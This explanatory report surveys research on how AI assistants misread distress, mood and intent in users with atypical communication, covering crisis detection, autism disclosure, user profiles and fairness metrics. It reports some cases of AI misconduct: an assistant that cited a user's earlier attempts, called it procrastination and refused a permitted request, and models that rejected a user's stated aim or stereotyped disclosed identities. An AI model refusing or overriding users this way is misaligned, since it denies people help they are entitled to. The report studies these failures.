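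Models can also respond to a hint with sympathy but little practical help. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), one open model nearly always expressed empathy and advised people to seek some kind of help. But the odds that it encouraged them to contact a specific service were 27 times as high when they disclosed suicidal thoughts as when they expressed hopelessness. Some difference is reasonable, since many people who feel hopeless are not suicidal, but a suicidal person who can only say that nothing will get better would rarely get a phone number.

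People may also express distress by asking for help with a task. The research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users in crisis. According to Axios, leading models had become far less likely to encourage suicide outright, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. This could matter for people who find it easier to ask for something practical than to describe a feeling, although the study didn't compare groups of users.

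*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that recognition is no longer the main problem. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and listed what a good reply should contain. Among 25 recent models, the median met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis. Even when a model met all of them, it left out at least one recommended step towards help 35.3% of the time. Most of these replies still offered some way to reach a person. In a sample of these cases, only 5.5% had no such offer anywhere in the conversation.

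This is encouraging, but professionals wrote those messages, so the messages express distress the way professionals expect. People who express it differently may be served less well. One model's service, for example, returned no reply to 34.2% of conversations in which the user's agitation was escalating, compared with 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues suggest that its safety filter reacts to the wrong signal. Anyone whose distress usually takes the form of agitation would be more likely to get no reply.

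### Local slang and other languages

A detector that relies on familiar words will have trouble with slang. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,003 prompts with indirect expressions of suicide, self-harm and distress, mostly from Singaporean sources. Local practitioners described young people writing "sewer slide" for suicide and "barcode" for self-harm scars. An assistant could take either term literally. It could also mistake a harmless figure of speech for a sign of crisis, as in the researchers' example "Work is killing me today".

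Professionals also disagree about such messages. Three peer-support workers and three clinicians labelled the same 30 cases. For each case, they chose all the labels they thought applied to what the writer intended, why they had written the message and how to respond. Tan and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two people both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. The index averaged .507 among peer-support workers and .545 among clinicians.

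An overlap of about half can reflect substantial agreement. Two practitioners who each chose three labels and agreed on two would score 2/4, or .5. The measure also counts disagreement about the best response, so two people could agree that a writer was suicidal and still score low. Even so, a developer who trains a detector on one practitioner's labels is partly adopting that person's view of what counts as a crisis.

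The benchmark doesn't directly measure how often models miss these expressions. Models rewrote most of the prompts, and other models scored the replies using reference answers generated to imitate the six practitioners. No one asked the original writers what they meant.

*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) used better labels. Its data came from 383 real calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention line. Operators asked callers about suicidal thoughts using the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a standard interview. The labels are the operators' records, but they are based on what callers said about themselves.

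The researchers tested models on transcripts in Levantine Arabic and on machine translations into English. A call counted as high-risk if the caller mentioned a method, an intention to act or a plan, and the test set contained 18 such calls.

| Model and language | High-risk calls found before training | After training | False alarms after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic-centred model, Arabic transcripts | 0 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 3 of 42 |
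| General model, English translations | 11 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 6 of 42 |

The two rows differ in both model and language. After training, the general model found 10 of the 18 calls from the Arabic and 16 from the English, so translation apparently helped this model. The Arabic-centred model found 12 in either language. With so few calls, these differences may be partly luck.

The best models had more trouble separating milder suicidal thoughts from other distress than identifying high-risk calls. The Arabic-centred model found 5 of 39 calls with such thoughts before training and 29 after. The researchers suggest that people talk about a plan directly, while a vague wish to be dead sounds much like the general distress of many other callers. An untrained detector could therefore work acceptably for people who state a plan in English and still miss most people who hint in Arabic. The leading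 assistants of 2026 are much more capable than these models, but would need separate testing.

### When a sign of depression doesn't apply

People with depression tend to use words such as "I", "me" and "my" more often. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this holds for both Black and White Americans. The researchers compared Facebook posts from 868 people, half Black and half White, with similar ages and genders in each half. Participants reported their symptoms on a standard depression questionnaire.

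White participants used these words more the more depressed they were, while Black participants used them more overall but about equally at every level of depression. As with the habitually terse user, the cue is common but carries almost no information. A detector that relied on it would raise false alarms about Black users who weren't depressed and couldn't recognise those who were.

Rai and colleagues then trained models to predict depression from the posts. Predictions from a model trained on White participants' posts correlated .39 with the depression scores of other White participants and .13 with those of Black participants. A model trained on Black participants' posts also reached only .13 for Black participants, compared with .20 for White participants. A lack of training examples from Black participants therefore doesn't fully explain the weak predictions for them. Depression may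 show in features of their language that the researchers didn't measure, or it may show less in their Facebook posts.

The study grouped people by race rather than dialect, and it measured depression rather than suicide risk. Its models relied on word counts and older language technology. A modern assistant can ask questions and read a whole conversation, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with one.

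In the closest later study, *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed the writer's stated identity but kept the language the same. They added a sentence such as "I'm Black", "I'm disabled" or "I'm an immigrant" to the start of each of more than 1,300 posts about distress or suicidal thoughts, then had six models reply to every version. The added sentence made little difference to how often the models recognised suicide risk or offered crisis resources.

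However, several models were more likely to attribute the person's distress to adversity linked to a marginalised identity, even though the post made no such connection. Someone who mentions a disability and then describes a miserable job could be told that living with a disability must be exhausting. Goel and colleagues call this "compassionate othering". In this report's terms, it is stereotyping rather than misreading. The study can't show how models handle an unusual way of writing because the posts never changed, and autism was not among the identities it included.

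### Autistic people and suicide risk

Autistic people have high rates of suicidality, as noted earlier, so even if crisis detection missed autistic people in crisis at the same rate as everyone else in crisis, a larger share of autistic people would go without help. There are also reasons to expect that it misses them more often.

The psychologist Sarah Cassidy and colleagues tested the Suicidal Behaviors Questionnaire-Revised, a short and widely used screening tool, with autistic and non-autistic adults. They found it didn't measure quite the same thing in both groups, and autistic adults often understood the questions differently than the designers intended. They later developed an adapted version for autistic adults. One of the original questions asks whether the person has ever told someone that they might kill themselves. A person at low risk could answer "no", but so could someone who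 has no one to tell or cannot find the words.

This matters for AI because researchers use similar tools to build their tests. The Lebanese operators used the C-SSRS, Goel and colleagues used its screening questions to select posts, and Tan and colleagues based some of their labels on it. Cassidy and colleagues examined a different questionnaire, so we can only infer that the C-SSRS has the same problem. If it does, a detector could match every label and still miss the autistic people the questions missed.

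Alexithymia, which makes it hard to name one's own feelings, is another likely cause of missed crises. Someone with alexithymia might write that they have stopped sleeping and no longer open their post, without mentioning despair. A detector that looks for emotional words would find little in that message. A text system should more easily recognise the risk if the person describes a suicide plan, even without emotion, unless it treats the missing emotion as a sign that they aren't serious.

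False alarms are also likely. The user in Ma and colleagues' study who wrote from a public pool was plainly in distress, but nothing in the message suggested suicide. That person probably needed a quieter place, and a suicide helpline would have been little use. No study seems to have compared crisis detection for autistic and non-autistic users, so this evidence doesn't show how common either error is.

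### Why most flags can be wrong

Suicidal planning is rare among users in any given week, so even an accurate detector will be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk, borrowing OpenAI's figure for explicit signs, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The last two numbers are invented. The chance that a flagged user is at risk is:

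P(at risk | flagged) = (.95 × .0015) / (.95 × .0015 + .01 × .9985) = .001425 / .01141 ≈ .125

In a million users, the detector would correctly flag 1,425 people and wrongly flag 9,985, so about one flag in eight would be right. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

Now suppose that a group's way of writing raises its false alarm rate to 3%, with everything else unchanged:

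P(at risk | flagged) = .001425 / (.001425 + .03 × .9985) ≈ .045

Only about one in 22 flags for this group is correct. Among a million people, a rise of two percentage points in the false alarm rate adds about 20,000 false alarms every week.

These false alarms would probably fall on the same people repeatedly. If they occurred at random, 41% of users with a 1% weekly rate would get at least one in a year, compared with 79% of those with a 3% rate. But a person's writing style doesn't change at random from week to week, so some members of the group might never set off the detector while others would set it off constantly.

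A company that checked only whether its flags were equally reliable for both groups could miss this difference. Suppose suicide risk is also three times as common in the second group, at 0.45%. Then about one flag in eight is correct for this group too, but people in it who are not at risk are still flagged three times as often. To notice this, the company would need to know what share of the people not at risk in each group it had flagged.

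### Complaints about routing

Some users believe that OpenAI's system flags them too often. When the company took questions on Reddit after releasing GPT-5.1, many people complained about being routed to a different model. According to The Decoder, they said this happened when they vented about work, made emotional statements without suicidal intent, or played scenes with fictional violence in *Dungeons & Dragons*. Neurodivergent users described overly cautious reactions to neutral statements. One accused OpenAI of discriminating against people "who are safe and want to vent/unmask in chat". TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reports complaints that users couldn't turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened.

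These complaints can't show how often the system makes mistakes, or whether it makes more of them about neurodivergent people. People who post in OpenAI's forum are unusually engaged, and users whose conversations weren't switched had no reason to post. Some of the switches probably followed the system's policy, since venting about work is an emotional topic, and in those cases the complaint is about the policy itself.

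Many users also simply preferred GPT-4o, and that part of the dispute is out of date because OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The complaint about unmasking is harder to dismiss, because a user who has to sound calm to avoid a more cautious model is masking again.

### Choosing between the two errors

Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025) show in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* how steep the trade-off between misses and false alarms can be. They gave GPT-5 three sets of instructions for identifying suicidal posts: balanced, sceptical and highly sensitive. Their main data were Reddit posts, labelled suicidal if they came from a forum for suicidal people and non-suicidal if they came from a forum for teenagers. These labels are crude, since a teenager posting in either forum can be suicidal. They also used 1,605 indirect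 expressions of suicidal thoughts, all written by a language model.

| Model and instructions | Suicidal Reddit posts caught | Indirect posts caught | Teenagers' posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, balanced | 85% | 52% | about 14% |
| GPT-5, sceptical | 90% | 56% | about 15% |
| GPT-5, highly sensitive | over 99% | 99% | about 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini, balanced | 90% | 94% | about 6% |

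The last column is calculated from the published recall and F1 scores, assuming equal numbers of suicidal and non-suicidal posts, as in the full collection. The highly sensitive instructions almost eliminated misses, but they did so by flagging most of what teenagers wrote. The set of indirect posts contained no harmless ones, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100% on it.

GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, did better than GPT-5 on all three measures under the balanced instructions. So the trade-off applies to a given detector, and a better detector can reduce both errors. That would be best for people with unusual styles, because with the same detector, a developer can only protect them from one error by exposing them to more of the other.

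The right balance depends on what each error costs. Let p be the chance that a user is at risk, M the cost of doing nothing for someone who is, and F the cost of acting when someone isn't. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pM and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, so acting is better when:

p > F / (F + M)

If overlooking someone at risk is 100 times as bad as showing an unnecessary helpline banner, the system should show the banner whenever the probability that the user is at risk is above 1/101, or about 1%. An unnecessary message to a friend does more harm than a banner, because it can embarrass the user and reveal something private. If overlooking someone at risk is only 10 times as bad as sending an unnecessary message, the threshold for sending one rises to 1/11, or about 9%.

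In the earlier example, a flag meant a 12.5% chance of risk for most users and 4.5% for the group with more false alarms. The banner would be justified for both. The message to a friend would be justified for most users but not for that group, unless a further check, such as human review, first raised the chance that the flag was right. This supports OpenAI's decision to have reviewers check flags before the trusted contact is notified. But false alarms can do more harm when they are repeated. A banner is easy to ignore once, but someone who sees it every week may stop reading it or stop telling the assistant how they feel.

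Asking what the user means often has a smaller downside than either, and the practitioners who advised Tan and colleagues particularly recommended it when a single message leaves the situation unclear. Current models seem better at comforting people than at asking. The five systems tested gave support in 90.5% to 99.9% of the cases where the reference answers called for it, but asked a clarifying question in only 60.0% to 82.5% of the cases where the answers called for one.

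## Does it help to tell the assistant how one communicates?

Telling an assistant "I am autistic" changes its advice, often making it more cautious than the user may want. Telling it "I write bluntly, so don't read anything into it" looks more promising, because that corrects the assistant's likely misreading. But no one appears to have compared the two with real users.

### Naming a diagnosis

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, collected about 345,000 pieces of advice from six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They started with 12 stereotypes of autistic people and wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options for each. In the dilemma about introversion, colleagues invite a tired user out for drinks, and the user asks whether to go or rest. Models wrote 120 variations of each dilemma. Every model answered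 each variation ten times with no information about the user and ten times after the user said, in one of five phrasings, that they were autistic.

When users disclosed autism, the models advised them to decline the invitation in 61% to 84% of cases, depending on the model. Without the disclosure, the range was 16% to 44%. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the most, from 16% to 74%.

To check that each dilemma tested its stereotype, the researchers also had users describe themselves as having the trait in question. The table shows averages across the six models, calculated from the published counts.

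| Advice | No information | User states the trait | User discloses autism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a social invitation | 35% | 55% | 74% |
| Choose a favourite over something new | 42% | 69% | 82% |
| Stay home instead of going on a date | 34% | 54% | 46% |

In the first two rows, disclosing autism changed the advice more than stating the trait did. This is odd, because introversion is directly relevant to whether to go out for drinks, whereas some autistic people love going out. Disclosing autism also made most models less likely to recommend confronting someone who had been rude, but hardly affected advice about honesty or intellectually difficult tasks.

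Stereotypes explain only part of this. Disclosure and the trait often had their largest effects on the advice in different variations, and the average correlation between the two effects ranged from .01 to .33 across models. Wohn and colleagues suggest that models also become more cautious in general, and that they give autistic users answers based on assumptions about what such users want to hear.

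This is stereotyping rather than misreading, since the fictional users had no real wishes for the models to misread. The models were also fairly small or old and had to pick one of two options, whereas an assistant would normally discuss both. Not every difference is a fault, since a user who mentions autism presumably expects it to affect the answer, and resting may be good advice for someone who finds bars exhausting.

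In interviews, 11 autistic adults in the United States disagreed about the advice a model gave autistic users. When the model discouraged a user from asking someone out, one participant was furious and worried about the effect on that person, while another thought the advice made some sense. A third was glad of the caution because they didn't want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Others found such advice infantilising. One participant thought a reply was so cold it seemed meant for Spock, the unemotional alien in *Star Trek*, and this comment gave the study its title.

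Some participants assumed from the charts that the models were condescending, then judged them less harshly after reading a model's explanation, which focused on the user's comfort. The explanation may have corrected an unfair first impression, but a considerate tone can also make a stereotype easier to accept.

Most participants said they would still disclose their autism if they asked for this kind of advice. Several preferred to describe relevant traits instead, and one recommended asking the same question with and without the disclosure and comparing the answers. Users can already do this if the assistant doesn't remember the first conversation.

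Disclosing other identities can have a similar effect. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026), a model acknowledged a disclosed identity in 39 of 50 replies to mental health questions. Some replies added general assumptions, for instance about how gay men cope, that nothing else in the message supported.

### Describing a style instead

An assistant can use a person's description of their own style to interpret that person's cues. In the earlier invented example, the assistant knew only that one user in ten was habitually terse, and after one terse message it estimated a 42% chance that the user was frustrated. If the user says at the start that they always write tersely, and the assistant believes them, the estimate drops to 17%.

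The statement is even more useful if moods last for a whole conversation, in which case the assistant's estimate was still 43% after three terse messages. If it knew that the user was habitually terse, the odds of frustration would be:

(.70 / .60)³ × (.15 / .85) ≈ .28

That is a probability of about 22%. Saying "I am autistic" provides much weaker evidence about terseness, since many autistic people write at length.

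Telling an assistant how one communicates only helps people who know how they come across. The advanced learners of English described earlier often didn't notice when their politeness formulas seemed out of place, so they could hardly have warned an assistant about them. The model also has to use what it is told, and there is only indirect evidence on whether it does.

Two studies on predicting people's opinions suggest that a group label is a poor substitute for a description of the person. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that written descriptions of people's values contained more usable information about how they rated things than their demographics did. *ExpertIVS* (2026) found that demographics added little when a model simulating someone's survey answers already had a description of their values. Neither study involved reading a user's mood.

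For NeuroBridge, Haroon and colleagues wanted GPT-4o to play a direct, literal character. They explain that they gave it examples of this style and never mentioned autism, to keep out the model's biases about it. They didn't build a second version that used the word, so the effect of leaving it out is untested.

The closest test with recent models is *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, which compared 576 replies from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some conversations had no user profile. Others had a profile that named a condition such as autism or ADHD and gave the user's traits and preferred ways of communicating. A third set added explicit instructions, including one not to advise the user to hide their traits.

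The profile alone made the replies more direct. Hedges such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from about two per reply to fewer than one for every two replies. But the profile hardly changed how much the models encouraged masking, which two language models scored from 0 to 4. Claude's average score was 0.56 without the profile, 0.58 with it, and 0.31 with both the profile and the instructions. GPT-5's averages were 0.78, 0.76 and 0.50. Users may therefore need to say what they want the assistant to do differently, as well as how they communicate. The profile included both a diagnosis and a communication style, so the study can't show which made the replies more direct.

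The instructions could also lead a model to overrule the user. In one message, someone whose boss kept telling them to "read the room" asked how to force themselves to act more normal. With the full instructions, both models rejected the aim of acting normal before offering other strategies, and one called the situation "a them problem, not a you problem". Some autistic people would find that a relief, but someone worried about losing their job might have wanted an answer to the question they asked.

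### Personas, examples and profiles

A model might understand autistic users better if it took an autistic person's perspective. Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Beyond Keywords*, asking four small open models to decide whether sentences were ableist, meaning that they demeaned or discriminated against autistic people. Two autistic graduate students provided the correct answers.

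The researchers tried giving the models personas, such as an annotator who had scored very high on a questionnaire about autistic traits, and sentences that autistic people or people with accepting attitudes had already labelled. Neither substantially improved agreement with the students. The models still flagged "aspie" as ableist when autistic people used it about themselves, and still failed to flag descriptions of autism as a "deficit", despite 58 examples in which people had labelled such language as anti-autistic.

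The models relied on keywords, much as a careless reader judges a message by a missing "please". But their task was to judge sentences, not to understand a user, and today's leading models may learn far more from examples than these did. An autistic persona is also a group label, so it may only call up what the model associates with autistic people.

Muniganti, Doctor and colleagues tried a more specific description in *ATTUNE*. Their profile rates a user from 1 to 5 on seven preferences: literal language, length, metaphor, visual complexity, pace, how explicitly the assistant names emotions, and how far it avoids giving orders. Any rating other than the neutral 3 can trigger a fixed instruction to the model. For example, a 4 or 5 for literal language triggers an instruction to be direct and avoid idioms.

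They tested four versions of Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, on ten requests from each of four invented users. The second version had the profile in its instructions, and the third also had a rule against recommending eye contact, small talk and other forms of masking. The fourth had both the profile and the rule, and was fine-tuned (trained further) on 1,447 examples. A language model scored the replies from 1 to 5.

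| Measure | No profile | Profile | Profile and masking rule | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.05 | 3.35 | 3.27 | 3.52 |
| Respect for autonomy | 3.31 | 3.63 | 3.61 | 3.66 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.19 | 3.15 | 3.29 |
| Insufficient replies | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% | 2.5% |

All versions with a profile scored at least a full point lower for helpfulness. Muniganti and colleagues argue that this score favors long, dense answers that would overwhelm some of these users. They are partly right, but some of the short replies do seem incomplete. For example, a user who asked about their rights to workplace accommodations learned only the name of the main law and that they could ask for adjustments.

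Another user described a meltdown in a supermarket, and the fine-tuned model replied that they seemed to be feeling very upset. This user had asked in their profile for the assistant to name emotions fairly explicitly, and "upset" is a reasonable guess, but someone else might have described the same experience as numbness or exhaustion. A profile like this can make an assistant state more inferences about feelings without making those inferences more accurate.

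Much of the benefit seems to come from the profile rather than the fine-tuning. For the user who most disliked being told what to do, the profile alone reduced commands from four to one and raised invitations such as "you could" from one to four. The fine-tuned model produced no commands and five invitations. These counts are tiny, and no autistic people helped design the profile or judged the replies, so it is unclear whether the intended users would like the result.

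### Inferring better

Developers could make the assistant's inferences more accurate instead of relying on users to explain themselves. The best argument for this is that users wouldn't have to do anything, so it could also help people who don't know that their style is unusual. An assistant could learn how someone usually writes from their earlier messages and react only when a new message differs from that. Comparing a message with the previous one helped Saito and colleagues' detectors somewhat, though it did not help GPT-5.1.

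Fine-tuning can also teach models to ignore irrelevant information about a user. Fang and colleagues, who had found that remembered profiles made models worse at a test of emotional understanding, trained two very small models on 500 examples in which the better answer disregarded the profile. One model's score on the test rose from 53.3% to 63.7%, and the gap between its scores with privileged and disadvantaged profiles shrank from 5.5 points to 2.3 and reversed direction. However, its score for following instructions fell from 59.5% to 55.4%, which would outweigh the gain for a user who has asked the model to take them literally.

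An assistant can also use detailed knowledge of a user as a reason not to listen to them. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public reports of assistants that used past exchanges to question or refuse a request. In one, a user asked for one more image prompt as a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the behaviour procrastination and refused to help.

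Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people. When the assistant replaced the action the user had requested with a letter suspending the arrangement, 75% sent the letter. Eleven of them said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel. An assistant with a good personal baseline could make the same mistake if it treated a change of mind as out of character.

### Inferring less

The opposite remedy is to answer what the user wrote without responding to their mood. If a user wrote "No. Do it again.", the assistant would write a new summary without apologizing. This avoids most false alarms and requires no personal data. It also treats users more equally, because a user who is always terse would get the same reply as one who is irritated.

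An assistant that infers less about its users will also miss more of what they mean or feel. If it answered only the literal question, it would fail someone who hints at suicide, take sarcasm at face value, and misread indirect requests such as "Can you open this file?", which is rarely a question about ability. Inferring less is therefore best suited to routine tasks, where overlooking a user's irritation does little harm.

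It doesn't require the assistant to ignore feelings that users state, as the overwhelmed user at the public pool did. The assistant can also act on a guess without announcing it, for example by shortening its next answer when a user might be annoyed. If the guess is wrong, the user gets a slightly shorter answer rather than an unwanted remark about their feelings, but they can't correct the guess because they don't know the assistant made it.

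### Asking, and showing the guess

An assistant can ask what the user means, and this can work without any disclosure or stored history. The autistic advisers to NeuroBridge recommended that its simulated character ask "Do you mean X or Y?" when a message was unclear, instead of assuming one meaning, because that was how they handled uncertainty themselves. Someone with alexithymia may also find it easier to choose between two options than to answer an open question about how they feel.

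Models seldom ask clarifying questions unprompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions. More than half were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When told to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers. The study used models from the GPT-4.1 generation and earlier, and ambiguity about a film is easier to spot than ambiguity about a user's mood.

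Making a model ask more questions has drawbacks. In simulated conversations in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a strategy built on clarifying questions cut the average number of incorrect assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28, but the average conversation length rose from 1.90 to 4.20 and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. A more selective strategy reduced incorrect assumptions only to 0.68, but it barely lengthened the conversations and was slightly more accurate than using no strategy.

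An assistant can also ask a question when it could have helped immediately. One *ATTUNE* user asked how to handle a job interview, and the fine-tuned model replied only with a question about which part felt most challenging.

If the assistant's best guess is that the user is calm, asking about their mood is worthwhile when:

cost of asking < P(frustrated) × cost of missing the frustration

After one terse message, an assistant that doesn't know the user's style should ask about their mood if asking would do less than 42% as much harm as missing a bad mood. Once the user has said that they are always terse, that threshold falls to 17%. People who describe their style should therefore get fewer questions about their mood.

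An assistant could show users its assumptions about them and let them correct any errors, instead of asking. The user-model dashboard described earlier did this for traits such as age, and the experiments that steered models' assumptions suggest that a correction could change the reply. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes a tool called Latent Mirror. A user could use it to ask why the assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes, then find and change the assumption responsible. Users could also inspect emotional cues, but the tool is only a proposal. Some of the people Wohn and colleagues interviewed wanted something simpler, such as a menu for entering their traits.

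Such controls leave the work of correcting the assistant to the person being misread. Checking a list of assumptions could be tiring for someone who is already overwhelmed, and slow for someone who selects each word with their eyes. It would make sense to show a guess only when it would change the reply in a way that matters.

### Asking other people to adapt

NeuroBridge asks non-autistic people to change how they communicate, whereas all these other remedies change the assistant or ask something of its user. Participants chat with the literal character about a topic they like and choose among three versions of each message they write. If they pick an ambiguous one, such as "Is there a way to speed this up?", the character asks whether they want to know if it is possible or how to do it. The program then explains the misunderstanding and suggests a clearer message.

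Twelve non-autistic people at a US university tried it. They agreed that it helped them recognise differences in communication style, with an average rating of 5.83 out of 7. But one thought afterwards that the character's comprehension was a bit below average, the sort of stereotype the project was meant to counter. The study did not test whether anyone communicated better afterwards.

Practice of this kind wouldn't directly change how an assistant reads its users. Nobody seems to have tried it with the people who label emotions or rate replies for AI companies, but that might help indirectly, since a model can learn their misreadings.

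### The privacy cost

Disclosing a diagnosis gives the company behind the assistant sensitive information, and if memory is on, it may also affect later conversations about unrelated things. One participant in Wohn and colleagues' study said they might disclose their autism only in a temporary chat, to keep control over how the assistant used it. The researchers recommend letting users withdraw a disclosure without deleting the conversation that contains it.

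A detailed communication profile can reveal what the user left out, whereas a sentence such as "I write bluntly" reveals much less. Muniganti and colleagues warn that their seven ratings implicitly reveal disability status, which European and UK data protection law treats as a special category of data. They recommend keeping profiles encrypted on the user's device and never sharing them with third parties. An assistant that works out someone's style from months of messages could build a similar profile without the user deciding to disclose anything.

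## How can one test whether an assistant misreads some users more than others?

In the most direct test, researchers would ask users with typical and atypical communication how they feel while they talk to an assistant, then compare their answers with the assistant's guesses. Nobody seems to have run such a test, but the methods exist and a small team could probably manage it. The result would depend heavily on which errors the team counted and what it accepted as the right answer.

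### Three numbers for each group

Take frustration as the state to test. For each turn, the testers need to know whether the user was frustrated and what probability of frustration the assistant gave. They also need a cut-off, such as 50%, above which they count the assistant as having inferred frustration. Then:

miss rate = frustrated turns below the cut-off / all frustrated turns

false alarm rate = calm turns above the cut-off / all calm turns

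Calibration, the third number, needs no cut-off. An assistant is calibrated for a group if, among the turns to which it gives a 70% chance of frustration, the user is frustrated about 70% of the time. The assistant in the earlier invented example is not calibrated for the habitually terse user, because it estimates a 59% chance of frustration when the true figure is 17%.

The three generally cannot all be equal across groups when one group is frustrated more often than the other. Suppose an assistant gives every turn a score of either 70% or 10%, and both scores are perfectly calibrated for both groups. Group B is frustrated more often, perhaps because it gets worse answers.

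| In 1,000 turns | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Frustrated turns | 160 | 280 |
| Turns with a 70% score | 100 (70 frustrated) | 300 (210 frustrated) |
| Turns with a 10% score | 900 (90 frustrated) | 700 (70 frustrated) |
| Miss rate | 90/160 = 56% | 70/280 = 25% |
| False alarm rate | 30/840 = 3.6% | 90/720 = 12.5% |

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version of this, using average scores instead of miss and false alarm rates. The core of the argument is short. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its rate of frustration, p. Let s₁ be the average score for frustrated turns and s₀ the average for calm ones. Then:

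p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀ = p, so p = s₀ / (1 − s₁ + s₀)

If two groups have the same s₁ and s₀, the formula gives them the same p, so groups with different rates of frustration can't match on both averages. The only exception is an assistant that is always certain and always right, for which the formula becomes 0/0.

The proof grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives a formula for yes-or-no flags, which is handy for testing assistants too:

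false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − miss rate)

Here v is the share of flags that are correct, which is 70% for both groups in the table. Testers can use the formula to calculate how large a gap the different rates of frustration alone would produce.

A higher false alarm rate for one group therefore does not by itself show that the assistant misunderstands that group's cues. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this point about courts, and adds that less accurate predictions can lower a group's false alarm rate. Still, calm users in Group B get unwanted apologies 3.5 times as often as calm users in Group A, whatever the cause.

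Calibration can also mislead on its own. An assistant that gave every turn its group's average rate of frustration as a score would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which turns were frustrated. It therefore makes sense to report all three numbers along with each group's rate of frustration. The clearest sign of misreading would be if turns scored as 70% likely to show frustration did so 70% of the time in one group and 30% in the other.

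*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial way out of the conflict by showing that a system can keep calibrated scores and make separate yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates across groups. In the example above, the assistant would have to treat two turns with the same score differently depending on the user's group, so it would need to know, for instance, who is autistic.

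### What to accept as the right answer

Testers can use content-matched pairs to check for this without knowing the correct reading of each message. They give the model two messages that make the same point in different styles, like the learners' emails and native rewrites in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, and check whether its guess changes. But a rewrite can also change the meaning. For example, adding "if you have a moment" to a blunt request also implies that the writer can wait.

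A changed guess isn't necessarily a mistake. If most people who type "No. Do it again." are annoyed, a model should rate annoyance as more likely after that message than after a polite version. Matched pairs show how much a style changes a model's guess, but not whether the change is too large for a particular group.

An assistant's readings can be scored against observers' labels, but those labels reflect the observers' own norms, so a model that repeats their mistakes is marked correct. Training the observers doesn't remove the problem, since even the practitioners who labelled cases for VEILED-SH agreed on only about half their labels. It is more useful to compare the observers' error rate with the assistant's. If strangers misread autistic users as often as the assistant does, the assistant has probably not made things worse.

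Self-report labels fit the question best, but they are less reliable for users who have alexithymia, or difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings. *Emotional self-awareness in autism*, a meta-analysis, found severe alexithymia in 41.0% of autistic participants and 4.9% of non-autistic ones. If frustrated users answer "not frustrated" because they can't identify the feeling, the assistant's correct guesses will count as false alarms. This will happen mostly in the autistic group, so the test may find a bias that comes from the labels rather than the assistant. An "I can't tell" option would help, as would asking what the user wants, which may be easier to answer than a question about feelings.

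Memory is less of a problem if testers ask people how they feel at the time, a method psychologists call ecological momentary assessment. *A systematic review of ecological momentary assessment in autism research* (Chen, Xi and colleagues, 2024) covered 32 such studies with 930 autistic participants. When prompts arrived at unpredictable times, participants answered 72% of them on average. The studies that compared response rates found no difference between autistic and non-autistic people. But many of the reviewed studies excluded people with an intellectual disability, so it is less clear how well the method would work for them.

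### Does a cue mean the same thing in both groups?

Even with good labels, error rates don't show which cues cause the errors. Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people in two groups answer it differently despite having the same level of whatever the questionnaire measures.

*Is the Autism-Spectrum Quotient a Valid Measure of Traits* found that, on 5 of the 50 items in a questionnaire about autistic traits, autistic adults answered differently from non-autistic adults with the same level of those traits. For example, they were more likely to say they would rather go to a library than a party, and less likely to say they enjoyed social occasions.

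The same check works for cues. Frustration takes the place of the trait, and a terse message counts as a "yes". Testers sort the turns by how frustrated users said they were, then compare the two groups' odds of being terse at each level. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the levels into one odds ratio:

α = Σ(aₖdₖ / nₖ) / Σ(bₖcₖ / nₖ)

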